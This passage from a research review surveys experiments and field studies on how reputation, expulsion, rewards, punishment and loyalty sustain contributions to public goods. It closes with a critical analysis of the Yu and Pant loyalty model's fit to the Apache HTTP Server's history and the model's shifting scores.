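The results fit the theory of Panchanathan and Boyd, in which reputation can also enforce conduct that does not benefit the group. Milinski, Semmann, Krambeck and Theo Bakker found something similar when they let students donate to UNICEF between rounds of mutual aid. In each of 12 groups, they secretly instructed one student either always to donate or never to donate, and to help other members half of the time. The other members refused to help these donors 30 per cent of the time and these non-donors 52 per cent of the time. Each mark given to charity brought back only about a third of a mark, so donating earned students respect but left them with less money.

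In *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2005), two groups contributed to separate pools, then exchanged some members for the mutual-aid rounds. A good reputation was also valuable with people who had no stake in the pool. Goodwill from outsiders might therefore help a community support a pool, provided the outsiders can see the record of contributions.

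### Choosing partners and expelling members

Members can also use records to decide whom to play with. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), participants played for 20 rounds and periodically ranked each other as prospective partners. The experimenters used these rankings to form new groups. Contributions and earnings were higher than in fixed groups. High contributors ended up together, and the order in which groups formed exactly matched their ranking by contributions.

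Some of this improvement came from selfish members who imitated cooperators to get into better groups. Page and colleagues compared the middle of the game with the last round, when imitation no longer brought any benefit, and concluded that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money.

Partner choice needs some way to keep free-riders out. Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let people join any group they liked, and members contributed only 52 per cent of their tokens overall. Free-riders followed the cooperators from group to group, and the cooperators kept moving to escape them.

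Cinyabuguma and colleagues' expulsion treatment gave members this protection. After each round except the last, the 16 members saw the same records as in the baseline and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half of the current members voted against someone, that person moved permanently to another group, where endowments were half as large, and each member who voted for the expulsion paid a quarter of a token. Participants could see how many votes each person received, so an unsuccessful vote served as a warning.

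Contributions began at 83 per cent and reached 98 per cent in round twelve among the remaining members. In sessions where participants played the expulsion game twice, contributions in the second game began at 95 per cent, and in rounds ten to thirteen every remaining member contributed everything. Members expelled only the lowest contributors, sometimes along with the next lowest. Each vote against a member was associated with an increase of about 0.4 tokens in that member's next contribution, out of a possible 10.

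When all 16 members contribute fully, each earns 32 tokens per round. A member who free-rides once gains 8 tokens, but after expulsion can expect about 5 per round, because the second group is too small for its pool to be profitable. Free-riding therefore made little sense until near the end. In round fourteen, free-riding still gained a member 8 tokens, and expulsion cost only 5 if nobody was going to contribute in round fifteen. Contributions slipped slightly in round fourteen and collapsed in round fifteen, when members could no longer vote.

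Expulsion raised earnings less than it raised contributions. In the sessions where the expulsion game followed the baseline, groups had lost 4.5 members on average by the end. Even if all the remaining members contribute fully, each then earns 23 tokens instead of the 32 they would earn in a full group. Counting the expelled members, who earn 5 tokens each, the 16 participants average about 18 tokens. That is 36 per cent of the way from 10, the payoff when nobody contributes, to 32. With 1.25 members expelled, as in the second game of the repeated sessions, the average is 80 per cent of the way. Average earnings were still higher in all twelve expulsion games than in any of the four baseline games, even with expelled members included.

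The threat of expulsion also depended on people who were not purely selfish. A selfish member has no reason to pay for a vote when everyone else is known to be selfish. Expelling someone cost members more than the voting fee, because expelled members had contributed just over 6 tokens on average in their last round, worth about 1.2 tokens to each remaining member. Yet members did vote, and others expected them to.

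Contributions fell more gently at the end in experiments where people had sorted themselves into groups or talked to each other. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the threat of expulsion left members with no chance to develop trust. A one-time threat may also become less effective early. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, participants could expel others only once, after round five of fifteen. One version added a vote after round ten on punishing the remaining members, which raised contributions before the vote.

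People may not need to choose their own partners if someone else can sort them equally well. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) reviewed 62 papers on group formation in social dilemmas. Their meta-analysis found no difference in cooperation between studies in which participants formed the groups and studies in which experimenters did. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up with like-minded partners when people chose for themselves. Cooperators were very sensitive to free-riders in both cases, so the benefit of a record may depend less on who uses it than on whether it keeps free-riders and cooperators apart.

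### Kindness or confusion

Every error in a linear game looks like cooperation, so critics have long suspected that some participants contribute only because they do not understand the game. If this confusion fades with practice, it could also explain why contributions decline.

In 1995 Andreoni tried to separate confusion from a taste for cooperation by paying some participants according to how their earnings ranked against other people's. Contributing helps others and so lowers the contributor's own rank, which removes a cooperative person's reason to contribute. He attributed any remaining contributions to confusion. Andreoni and Croson summarise the results as showing that confusion accounted for at least a third of cooperation and a taste for cooperation for at least 43 per cent. Many participants seemed to understand that free-riding was profitable before they did it, and stopped cooperating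 only after others had failed to respond.

Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey gave each person a private value for keeping a token and changed it every round. Keeping the token was sometimes worth more than contributing it and sometimes less, so people could err by giving too much or too little. In 1997 they reported that people got satisfaction from the act of giving, but they found no significant evidence that people cared how much their giving benefited others. Unexplained choices became rarer as the game went on and contributions fell, which suggests that part of the decline came from people making fewer errors.

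Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West made a stronger case for confusion in 2013. Participants who did not know they were playing with other people contributed about as much as those in an ordinary game. Making the benefits to others more visible lowered contributions, the opposite of what one would expect from people who want to help. In 2016, with Claire El Mouden, they reported that people also match the contributions of computers, so apparent conditional cooperation may come partly from misunderstanding how to earn the most.

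The main reply to the confusion explanation is that participants still contribute more with people than with computers after careful training. Guangrong Wang and colleagues found this in 2024, after giving participants more training and checking that they understood which choice would earn the most. The researchers suggested that those who still contributed with computers were following a social norm. Games in which a selfish player would contribute more than zero do not settle whether confusion explains contributions. People contribute too much in those games as well, but they rarely choose the equilibrium amount, as one would expect if many were confused.

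If participants are confused, a first-round contribution of 50 per cent is a poor measure of goodwill. Confusion matters less for comparisons between rules, as long as the rules leave participants equally confused. Contributions also fell when the Hamburg students learned that mutual aid was over, and collapsed in the one round without an expulsion vote, which suggests that those participants understood their incentives quite well.

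### Short games and small stakes

Contributions decline in much the same way when the stakes are higher. Contributing everything meant giving up 25 cents per round in Andreoni's experiment and $2.50 in the one by Anderson and colleagues. Contributions fell from 48 to 12 per cent over ten rounds in Andreoni's fixed groups, and from 51 to 10 per cent over 11 rounds in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues. Both experiments used an m of 0.5, though the group sizes differed. Neither experiment is strong evidence about decisions that affect someone's livelihood, where the temptation to free-ride and the harm from losing a good name would both be far greater.

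The short length of the games is a bigger limitation. Most last 10 to 20 rounds, so a known end is always close, and full cooperation over a few rounds could still break down over months. Laboratory records are also unusually accurate, and a bad one disappears when the session ends. Pseudonyms help experimenters isolate the effect of a record within the game, but people who will meet again under their real names have more to lose.

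A single short game also gives participants little chance to learn what a reputation is worth. Andreoni and Croson cite experiments on other games in which people learned to build reputations only after playing several times. But experience can also reduce cooperation, because it teaches people to expect defection at the end. In later experiments with sequences of public-goods games, each of known length, participants invested more in their reputations from one game to the next when cooperation paid well and they had good information about each other.

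## Laboratory experiments: rewards, punishment and loyalty

Members can respond to a single free-rider by refusing to help them or voting to expel them, but both responses depend on something outside the pool. Other experiments add a second stage to each round, in which members see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to raise another member's earnings (a reward) or lower them (a punishment).

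### What a token buys

The results of these experiments depend heavily on the exchange rate between what the giver pays and what the receiver gains or loses.

| Ann spends one token on | Ben's earnings change by | The group's total changes by |
|---|---|---|
| A reward at 1 to 1 | +1 | 0 |
| A reward at 1 to 3 | +3 | +2 |
| A punishment at 1 to 1 | −1 | −2 |
| A punishment at 1 to 3 | −3 | −4 |

A reward at 1 to 1 only transfers tokens from one member to another, but at 1 to 3 each token spent creates two new ones, so members who reward each other grow richer even if nobody contributes to the pool.

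The rate also determines whether selfish members would keep rewarding each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each spend 4 tokens per round on rewarding the other, at a rate of 1 to 3. Each receives 12 and ends up 8 ahead. If Ann stops, she saves 4 tokens in that round, but if Ben then stops too, she loses 8 in every later round. With continuation probability δ, she does at least as well by continuing when 4 ≤ 8 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. At 1 to 1, each gets back exactly what they spend, so no continuation probability is high enough to make continuing worthwhile.

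Rewards support the pool only if members make them depend on contributions. A free-rider in the group of four gains 12 tokens, the value of one reward, so free-riding becomes unprofitable once two of the three others withhold their rewards. Two punishments of 12 tokens would have the same effect. But withholding a reward saves Ann 4 tokens, like refusing help in the mutual-aid model, while punishing costs her 4.

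### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter let each member assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point lowered the receiver's earnings from the pool stage by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens. If each of the others assigns one point, the free-rider loses 13.2 tokens and is left with 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. Selfish members who know when the game ends would not punish, even though it would cost each of them only 1 token.

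The same participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together for each set of ten, and others changed members every round.

| | Fixed groups, no punishment | Fixed groups, punishment | Reshuffled groups, no punishment | Reshuffled groups, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Share of the gap closed | 38% | 85% | 19% | 58% |
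| Contribution in the last round | 3.2 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Earnings improved much less than contributions. In round one, average earnings were about 40 per cent lower with punishment than without it. Punishment raised earnings from round four in fixed groups, but only in the last two rounds in reshuffled groups. By round ten, fixed groups with punishment earned about 26 tokens, roughly 20 per cent more than those without it. Although they were contributing 91 per cent of their tokens, their earnings were only about halfway from 20 to 32, because punishment used up much of the remaining gain.

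Members punished those who contributed less than the others, and punished them more the further they fell short. In fixed groups, 89 per cent of those punished for contributing less than their full endowment gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

People did not seem to punish in order to gain in later rounds. In two extra sessions, nobody ever met the same person twice, and contributions were not significantly different from those in the reshuffled groups. Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a member who had contributed 2 francs while the others gave between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a seven-point scale, but 4 when the others had given between 3 and 7. The answers were hypothetical, but they match the pattern of punishment in the game.

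### Rewards that only move money

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, compared rewards and punishment at a rate of 1 to 1. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. Each member had six tokens per round, worth 10 cents each if kept and 5 cents to every member if contributed, so m was 0.5. In the last ten rounds, nine groups could reward, nine could punish, nine could do both and nine could do neither. Members who could reward or punish received six more tokens, which they could keep or spend.

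Contributions fell from 53 to 44 per cent of tokens in the first ten rounds, before the second stage began. The chance to reward then raised contributions, but they later dropped below those of groups without a second stage. With punishment, contributions stayed higher than in those groups. Punishment reduced earnings at first and raised them only in the later rounds, when the threat alone seemed to be enough to sustain contributions. Groups that could both reward and punish had the highest contributions and earnings.

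Members began by using rewards more often than punishment, but rewards faded faster. The payoffs help to explain why. Contributing all six tokens costs a member 30 cents, so it pays only if it brings at least three more tokens in rewards. When all four members contribute and each gives away three tokens, they all get back what they gave, but each would earn more by keeping their own three. Sefton and colleagues add that a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone contributes, whereas members who expect rewards must keep receiving them.

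### Rewards that create money

Rewards lasted much better in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, an experiment by Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009). They put 192 people in Boston into groups of four for 50 rounds, without saying how many rounds there would be. The pool was the same as Fehr and Gächter's. After each round, members could spend 4 tokens to add 12 to any other member's earnings, to subtract 12, or to do either, depending on the version. Each member kept the same ID number throughout, so members knew who had rewarded or punished them.

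| Second stage | Groups | Groups that reached full contributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Punishment only | 10 | 8 |
| Rewards only | 11 | 8 |
| Both | 11 | 9 |

Rewards and punishment raised contributions about equally. Over the 50 rounds, members used rewards more often and punishment less often. Four groups reached full contributions without a second stage, which is possible under repeated-game theory when nobody knows which round is last.

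The least successful group with rewards earned more than the most successful group with punishment only. This follows from the exchange rate. A member who exchanges rewards with all three others gains 24 tokens per round, twice the 12 that full contributions to the pool would add. In every rewards-only group, members chose to reward at least half of the time, which adds at least 12 tokens to average earnings. Members of such a group would average at least 32 tokens per round even if no one contributed to the pool, and a group with punishment only could earn at most 32 tokens per member.

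Rand and colleagues point out that the extra income comes from the rewards themselves, and argue that such exchanges are common in real life. They also compare earnings as a percentage of the maximum, and find no significant difference between rewards and punishment. That scale has a drawback too, because members who do nothing earn 63 per cent of the maximum in the punishment game (20 of 32 tokens) and 36 per cent in the reward game (20 of 56). A group that earns 90 per cent of the maximum has therefore made 73 per cent of the possible gain over doing nothing in the punishment game, and 84 per cent in the reward game.

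The groups that could both reward and punish provide better evidence that rewards supported contributions to the pool. Contributions were higher in groups whose members were more likely to reward those who gave at least the group average. The likelihood of punishing low contributors was unrelated to contributions. This is a correlation across ten groups, so cooperative people might simply have both contributed and rewarded more, but the result held after adjusting for each group's first-round contributions.

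Rand and colleagues attribute their result to lasting identities, which let people return favours. In the experiment by Sefton and colleagues, the screen listed members in a new random order every round. But the two experiments also differed in the exchange rate, the length of the game and what people knew about its end, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of lasting identities. A rate of 1 to 3, for example, would have given even selfish members a reason to keep rewarding.

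### When punishment pays for itself

Punishment costs the most early in a game, before members have learned to expect it. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton therefore compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in fixed groups. Over 50 rounds, punishment raised contributions and earnings net of its costs. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter explains that free-riders learn there are punishers in the group, so members rarely have to carry out the threat.

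Knowing when the game would end undid some of this. Earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, people were trying their luck or punishing with impunity.

The long-run gain may also depend on early losses doing no lasting damage. Members of these groups got a fresh endowment every round, however much they had lost to punishment. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who injure a lazy companion and tire themselves out doing it, which leaves the whole group weaker for the next day's hunt. They argue that when losses carry over like this, heavy early punishment could cancel the benefit of a long game.

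### Retaliation and the punishment of contributors

Fehr and Gächter told members how many punishment points they had received but not who had assigned them. This protected punishers from retaliation, which workplaces and villages rarely do. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which members could punish those who had punished them. Members retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down.

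Longer games do not solve this problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) ran long games, some of which allowed a wide range of punishment strategies, including retaliation. Punishment raised earnings when members could not retaliate, as Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found. When members could retaliate, groups earned no more than groups without punishment.

Some members also punish people who contribute a lot. The reasons Fehr and Gächter's participants gave included wanting to earn more than the others and taking revenge on people they assumed had punished them. In Rand and colleagues' punishment groups, members punished above-average contributors more often than average ones. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game in 16 places. In some places people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this removed the benefit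 of punishment for cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Punishment therefore can't be expected to work everywhere as it did in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiments.

Punishers bear the cost of punishment even when it helps the group. Anna Dreber and colleagues had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an option to punish. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most rarely punished. In *Punisher pays*, Milinski and Rockenbach (2008) discuss this as a puzzle for evolutionary explanations of punishment.

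### Reputation alongside punishment

If members can damage a free-rider's reputation at no cost, they might stop paying to punish. Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested this in 2006 by combining a public-goods game with punishment, with a chance to refuse help to people with bad records (as in the Hamburg experiment), or with both. When both were available, members punished much less often, but they concentrated the remaining punishment on free-riders and made it more severe than when they had no other response. Having both options made cooperation more efficient, and participants who could choose between the versions preferred the one with both.

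This suggests that refusing help deals with ordinary lapses and punishment deals with the worst ones. It also fits Sefton and colleagues' finding that groups with two responses did better than groups with one. Rand and colleagues found no such advantage, but their groups with rewards alone were already doing well, which left little room for punishment to help.

### The pooled evidence

A 2011 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 estimates of how rewards and punishment affect cooperation in social dilemmas. Punishment raised cooperation by an average of 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person in a group with punishment would cooperate more than about 76 per cent of people in a group without it. For rewards, the figure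 would be about 70 per cent. Rewards and punishment both worked better when they cost the giver something, perhaps because people take this as a sign that the giver cares about cooperation.

In 2013 Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies of punishment from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trust each other more. This agrees with the evidence on punishing contributors, and suggests that punishment works best where people already agree on who deserves it.

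Both syntheses measure cooperation, not net earnings. Punishment lowered earnings by 40 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's first round, a loss that an analysis of contributions alone would miss. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether having the option to punish makes a group better off.

### Loyalty as a cost of breaking off

Rewards and punishment change what a member earns, whereas the loyalty that Foucart and Tan propose is a psychological cost of breaking off cooperation. They test this in a lending circle, where members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. Members are tempted to stop paying once they have had their turn.

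In their two-person version, Ann and Ben each have 40 rupees and decide at the same time whether to join. If either declines, both keep their 40. If both join, a coin toss decides who takes the pot first. If Ben wins, he can pay in for Ann's turn, which leaves him with 80 rupees and her with 60, or stop paying, which leaves him with 100 and her with 20. He therefore ends up with 20 rupees more if he stops, while Ann ends up with 40 less.

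They compared this with a trust game that has the same payoffs. In the trust game, only Ann makes the opening move, deciding whether to send Ben money. Ben then chooses between the same two outcomes.

Reciprocity predicts that Ben will pay more often in the trust game than in the circle, because Ann takes a risk by sending him money and he has a kindness to return. Joining the circle is not a kindness of this sort, because players gain on average by joining even if both intend to stop. Each then has an equal chance of ending up with 100 or 20, an average of 60, compared with 40 for not joining.

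Guilt theory makes the same prediction. It assumes that people feel bad when they fall short of what others expect of them. Ann can expect to gain from sending money in the trust game only if she thinks Ben is at least 50% likely to pay, so when she sends it, he can infer that she is counting on him. Her choice to join the circle gives him no information about what she expects.

Loyalty works in the opposite direction, because only in the circle have both players already taken a step together. Foucart and Tan add a cost of betrayal that grows with Ben's belief that Ann joined with the intention of paying in her turn. Ben pays when

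guilt × (how strongly he thinks she expects payment) + loyalty × (how likely he thinks it is that she meant to pay) ≥ 20,

where both beliefs run from 0 to 1. If Ben's guilt and loyalty are each worth 12 rupees and he is certain on both points, they add up to 24 and he pays. In the trust game only the 12 for guilt applies, so he keeps the money. If he is only 80 per cent sure on both points in the circle, the sum falls to 19.2 and he stops paying. Loyalty of this kind therefore depends on believing that the other person is loyal too.

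The experiment took place in a textile factory in Lahore, Pakistan, where lending circles are common. Of the 160 workers who took part, half played the lending circle and half the trust game (one was sent out for talking). They sat in groups of ten that they had formed themselves, and each played once with a member of their own group and once with someone from another group. The highest payment, 100 rupees, was about half a day's wage for an unskilled worker. Everyone made decisions in both roles without learning what their partners had done.

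| | Partner from own group | Partner from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the circle | 63 of 80 (79%) | 59 of 80 (74%) |
| Sent money in the trust game | 53 of 79 (67%) | 43 of 79 (54%) |
| Paid in the circle, among those who had joined | 50 of 63 (79%) | 38 of 59 (64%) |
| Paid in the trust game, everyone | 43 of 79 (54%) | 42 of 79 (53%) |
| Paid in the trust game, among those who had also sent money | 34 of 53 (64%) | 29 of 43 (67%) |

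(The paper charts the payment rates. The counts here follow from its percentages and test statistics.)

More people paid in the circle than in the trust game, as we would expect if loyalty matters. The fairest comparison is between people who joined the circle and people who sent money in the trust game, since both had chosen to cooperate. When partners came from the same group, 79 per cent of joiners paid, against 64 per cent of senders. This difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which assumes that loyalty can only raise payment. When partners came from other groups, joiners paid no more often than senders. The evidence for loyalty is therefore modest and limited to people who had chosen to sit together.

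Foucart and Tan acknowledge that people may instead feel more guilt in the lending circle because the game has a different structure. For later work, they suggest asking participants what they expected of each other, which would help to separate the two explanations, and testing loyalty in repeated and more complicated games. Repeated games matter for public goods because Foucart and Tan's players had made only one earlier joint decision, while real borrowers make many. William & Mary's *New study shows how and why cooperation declines over time* describes a study of more than 7,000 borrowers in Sierra Leone whose groups had to repay their loans jointly. Cooperation among them weakened over five years.

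## Field evidence on visible contributions

Field experiments test whether visibility also matters outside the laboratory, among people who will keep living near each other. Evidence from groups that have shared a pasture or a software project for decades covers much longer periods but lacks random assignment.

### Names on a sign-up sheet

In 2013 Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak published a field experiment with 2,413 people. A Californian electricity company wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioning when demand nearly exceeded supply. Everyone on the grid benefits from fewer power cuts, but only those who agree put up with warmer homes on the hottest days.

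In a field experiment, researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Residents signed up with either their name and unit number or a code that meant nothing to their neighbours, depending on the sheet. Three times as many people joined when names were visible, an effect more than four times as large as that of a $25 payment the company had previously offered.

Residents could see on either kind of sheet that others had signed, so the difference probably didn't come from learning that the programme was popular. Visibility also had a larger effect in apartment buildings, where neighbours often pass the same noticeboard, than in separate houses. It affected owners more than renters, who tend to move sooner. Both patterns fit the theory that people protect their reputations when others are likely to see their conduct and remember it.

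Participation tripled, but this closed only a small part of the gap, and most residents still did not join. Because joining was a single decision, the experiment provides little evidence about whether visibility can keep people contributing month after month.

### Votes, vaccines and places to stay

Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested how different degrees of visibility affected turnout in a 2006 primary election in Michigan. Before the election, they sent letters to about 80,000 households and compared their turnout with that of about 100,000 households that received no letter.

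| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| The same, and researchers will check who votes | 32.2% |
| The same appeal, with the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The same appeal, with the neighbours' records too, and a promise to send everyone an update | 37.8% |

Showing people's voting records to their neighbours raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, over four times as much as an appeal to civic duty alone. This method relied on the threat of embarrassment, which people may resent even if it works.

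Anne Karing (2024) tested coloured bracelets in Sierra Leone over 26 months. Clinics gave them to children to show whether their vaccinations were on time. Bracelets linked to an early vaccine, which parents found easy to get and did not value highly, had no discernible effect. Bracelets linked to a later vaccine, which took more effort and which parents valued more, raised full immunisation at age one by 9 percentage points. Visible records may therefore work best when they show something that other people respect. Vaccination also benefits the child directly, so the result is only partly about public goods.

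These experiments show how people behave when others can see them, but not whether others reward a good record. Jacobien van Apeldoorn and Arthur Schram studied the second question in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (2016), on a website whose members provide services to each other for free. They created profiles that differed only in their history and sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to help someone who had helped others, but a history of receiving help did not have this effect.

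Being observed has a much smaller average effect than the power-cut experiment might suggest. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis, found a small positive effect that varied considerably with circumstances. Openly observing people worked slightly better than merely making them feel observed. An earlier meta-analysis, by Northover and colleagues, found no overall effect from pictures of watching eyes.

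### Resources governed by their users

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries, with others that had failed. Free-riding in these systems usually means taking too much, but maintaining a canal or watching for cheats is also a public good. The successful cases shared several features, two of which are directly relevant to reputation. The users, or people accountable to them, monitored behaviour, and penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences.

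Monitoring often took little extra effort because it was part of ordinary work. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers took turns at the best sites, so anyone who fished out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was. The Swiss village of Törbel limited how many cows each household could send to the summer pasture. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, and this incentive to enforce the limit reduced second-order free-riding.

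Small first penalties are harder to explain. Suppose the group of four from the earlier sections fines a first lapse 4 tokens and every later one 20. After the fine, a selfish member gains 8 tokens by free-riding once but would lose 8 by doing it again. Graduated sanctions therefore give each member one profitable lapse, but an honest mistake brings only a small fine and does not end cooperation, as it would under grim trigger. Pant and Yu, who built a game around Ostrom's principle, argue similarly that mild first sanctions preserve the relationship, while escalation prevents systematic exploitation.

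Ostrom explains why users might follow the rules even when breaking them would be profitable. Many comply as long as they believe that most others do. A small fine shows the offender that people are watching and everyone else that rule-breaking gets noticed. In a village, offenders also have to face neighbours whose help they may need in other matters. Lasting groups can therefore reserve expulsion for the worst cases, whereas it was the only sanction available in the laboratory experiment.

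A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found good support for Ostrom's principles. In the same year, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 Ethiopian groups that managed forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators, as identified in an experiment, had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time monitoring. But the researchers did not assign members or rules to the groups. Groups whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier to set up patrols, and a healthy forest may itself encourage people to cooperate.

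### The Apache HTTP Server

Open-source software has the most complete public records of who contributed what. The Apache HTTP Server, a free program that delivers web pages, began in 1995 with eight volunteers and was the most widely used web server for most of its history. Millions of people use it, but 15 developers made more than 80 per cent of the code changes in its early years. Anyone can look up a developer's contributions, and developers who contribute well can gain the right to change the code directly and a seat on the committee that runs the project.

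Yu and Pant used this history in January 2026 to test the model in which loyalty raises a member's effort. They calculate each member's loyalty value as

0.30 × tenure + 0.35 × social integration + 0.20 × importance of role + 0.15 × stated commitment.

Yu and Pant put the average for the eight founders at 0.82 and the value for Roy Fielding, the main architect, at 0.95. The formula cannot produce 0.95 for Fielding, because his importance score is 0.20 and he would reach only 0.84 even with perfect scores on everything else. Yu and Pant instead judged that he weighted the project's success against personal recognition at nine to one, which gives 0.90, and raised this to 0.95 because he did documentation and code review that brought him no direct benefit.

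They then divided the years from 1995 to 2023 into four phases and used the model to predict the average effort in each. Average loyalty fell from 0.82 to 0.45 as the team grew from 8 to about 50, and predicted effort fell from 50.0 to 35.9, 14.5 and then 11.5. The prediction of 50.0 is five times the paper's maximum effort of 10. It is probably a ceiling, since 50 is the most an agent can contribute in the later software, Coopetition-Gym. If so, with the paper's values, founders with equal loyalty would all be predicted to contribute 50 whenever that loyalty was above about 0.44, so the prediction for the first phase could not distinguish moderate loyalty from very high loyalty.

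The prediction about individual founders has the same problem. Yu and Pant report that the model predicts the top founder contributes 3.8 times as much as the bottom one, close to the observed 4.2. But under their own formula, all eight founders would work at the ceiling, so the ratio would be 1.

### What 60 out of 60 measures

The January scoring gives each phase 15 points. Three are for whether the calculation settles on an answer, which doesn't depend on Apache's history. The other 12 are for ranking the phases correctly, matching a description of each and getting the trend between phases right. The scoring uses descriptions of the historical record, such as "high (founding burst)" and "declining", rather than measured effort.

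Any model whose predicted effort falls over time would therefore score well, and falling loyalty and a growing team make that fall almost certain. Yu and Pant also report a correlation of 0.983 between predicted effort and the phases' historical ranks, which run from 4 for the first phase to 1 for the last. The correlation calculated from their printed predictions is 0.97, but any four falling numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.77 with those ranks.

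Yu and Pant set the strength of the two loyalty effects using the Apache case, so they adjusted and tested the model on the same history. Their general instructions also allow users to revise loyalty values when predictions are wrong.

### Three scores for one project

The same research programme has credited the Apache case with three different scores.

| Where the score appears | Score | Effort of high-loyalty members relative to low-loyalty ones |
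|---|---|---|
| January 2026 paper | 60 of 60 | 15 times |
| April 2026 paper | 45 of 60 | 6 times |
| May 2026 paper and software documentation | 52 of 60 | 4 times (in the documentation) |

The April and May papers give their figures without explaining the change, but the documentation offers a likely reason for the score of 52. Coopetition-Gym's *ApacheProject-v0*, the page for the Apache game, divides the 60 points among five properties of the model, including whether selfish members behave as theory predicts and whether loyal members work harder. Only one property, worth 15 points, explicitly refers to matching data. The page also uses different phase dates and loyalty values. Its score therefore measures something different from the January paper's score, although the page attributes its 52 to that paper.

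The 45 is harder to trace because Yu and Pant attribute the six-fold difference in effort to four psychological mechanisms in the April paper, but the main model in the January paper has only two. The April score probably comes from another version of the model, perhaps an earlier draft, but nothing next to the figure confirms this.

Other scores in the programme also depend on the version. The score for the Apple App Store case study went from 43 of 51 points in April to 48 of 55 in May. For a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Yu and Pant reported in October 2025 that two versions of the model scored 46 and 58 out of 60, although they differed only in the shape of the function that turns contributions into value. Such scores may help in choosing between versions of a model under a fixed scoring scheme, but they are poor evidence that loyalty sustained Apache.

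### Loyalty inferred from contributions

Yu and Pant treat Fielding's architectural work, code review and documentation as signs of loyalty, then use that loyalty in their model to explain why he worked so hard. Lower contributions would not have contradicted this explanation, because they would have led Yu and Pant to infer less loyalty. Tenure raises the same problem, since people who stop contributing usually leave. So does the importance of a member's role, which Yu and Pant base partly on documented contributions.

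The circle is clearest in Yu and Pant's account of the rewrite that led to version 2.0, released in 2002. Five developers made about 70 per cent of the code changes in 2000 and 2001, while less active contributors mostly stayed with the old version. For this period, Yu and Pant raise the core developers' loyalty in their model from 0.82 to 0.85 and lower the others' from 0.45 to 0.35. The model then predicts that core developers contribute about 6.4 times as much as the others, close to the observed ratio of 6.

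Replacing the word "loyalty" with "paid working time" or "ambition" would leave every prediction unchanged. To test loyalty itself, researchers would need to measure it before the contributions, for example with a questionnaire, and check whether it predicts them better than pay or career plans do. They could also set the loyalty values using one phase and test them on the next. Yu and Pant instead give each phase its own average loyalty, so no phase is left for an independent test.

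### Pay, status and shared identity

Yu and Pant acknowledge that they leave out pay and career advancement. In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Roberts, Il-Horn Hann and Sandra Slaughter combined a survey of Apache developers with records of their contributions over time. Developers who were paid to take part, or who cared about status, contributed more than average. Intrinsic motivation, such as enjoying the work, did not significantly affect how much people contributed. Yu and Pant cite this study as support for high loyalty, but its findings fit reputation and career benefits better. Developers who contributed more rose in the project's ranks, and a higher rank strengthened their interest in status.

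Self-selection and shared identity also make the evidence harder to interpret. Volunteers who like the project and its members are more likely to join and stay, so a long record may reflect what they were like when they joined rather than any effect of the record on them. A public record also simultaneously makes a developer known to employers, respected by colleagues and more attached to the group. Observing the project over more years does not separate these effects.

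Random assignment can at least remove self-selection. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave informal awards to randomly chosen editors from the most active 1 per cent on Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopedia. Over the next 90 days, these editors were about 60 per cent more productive than similar editors who received no award from the researchers. Jana Gallus (2017) gave awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and more of them were still contributing a year later than newcomers who received no award. The awards were public but had no cash value, so recognition from peers can raise contributions even among people who already volunteer. These experiments do not show whether the editors valued the reputation, the sense of belonging or the thanks.

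## Simulations: imitating populations and trained agents

In a simulation, researchers can change one rule and run the same population again for thousands of rounds, whereas they can't rerun the Apache project with its public records removed. But to build a simulation, they first have to decide how its members make choices, and that decision sometimes determines the outcome.

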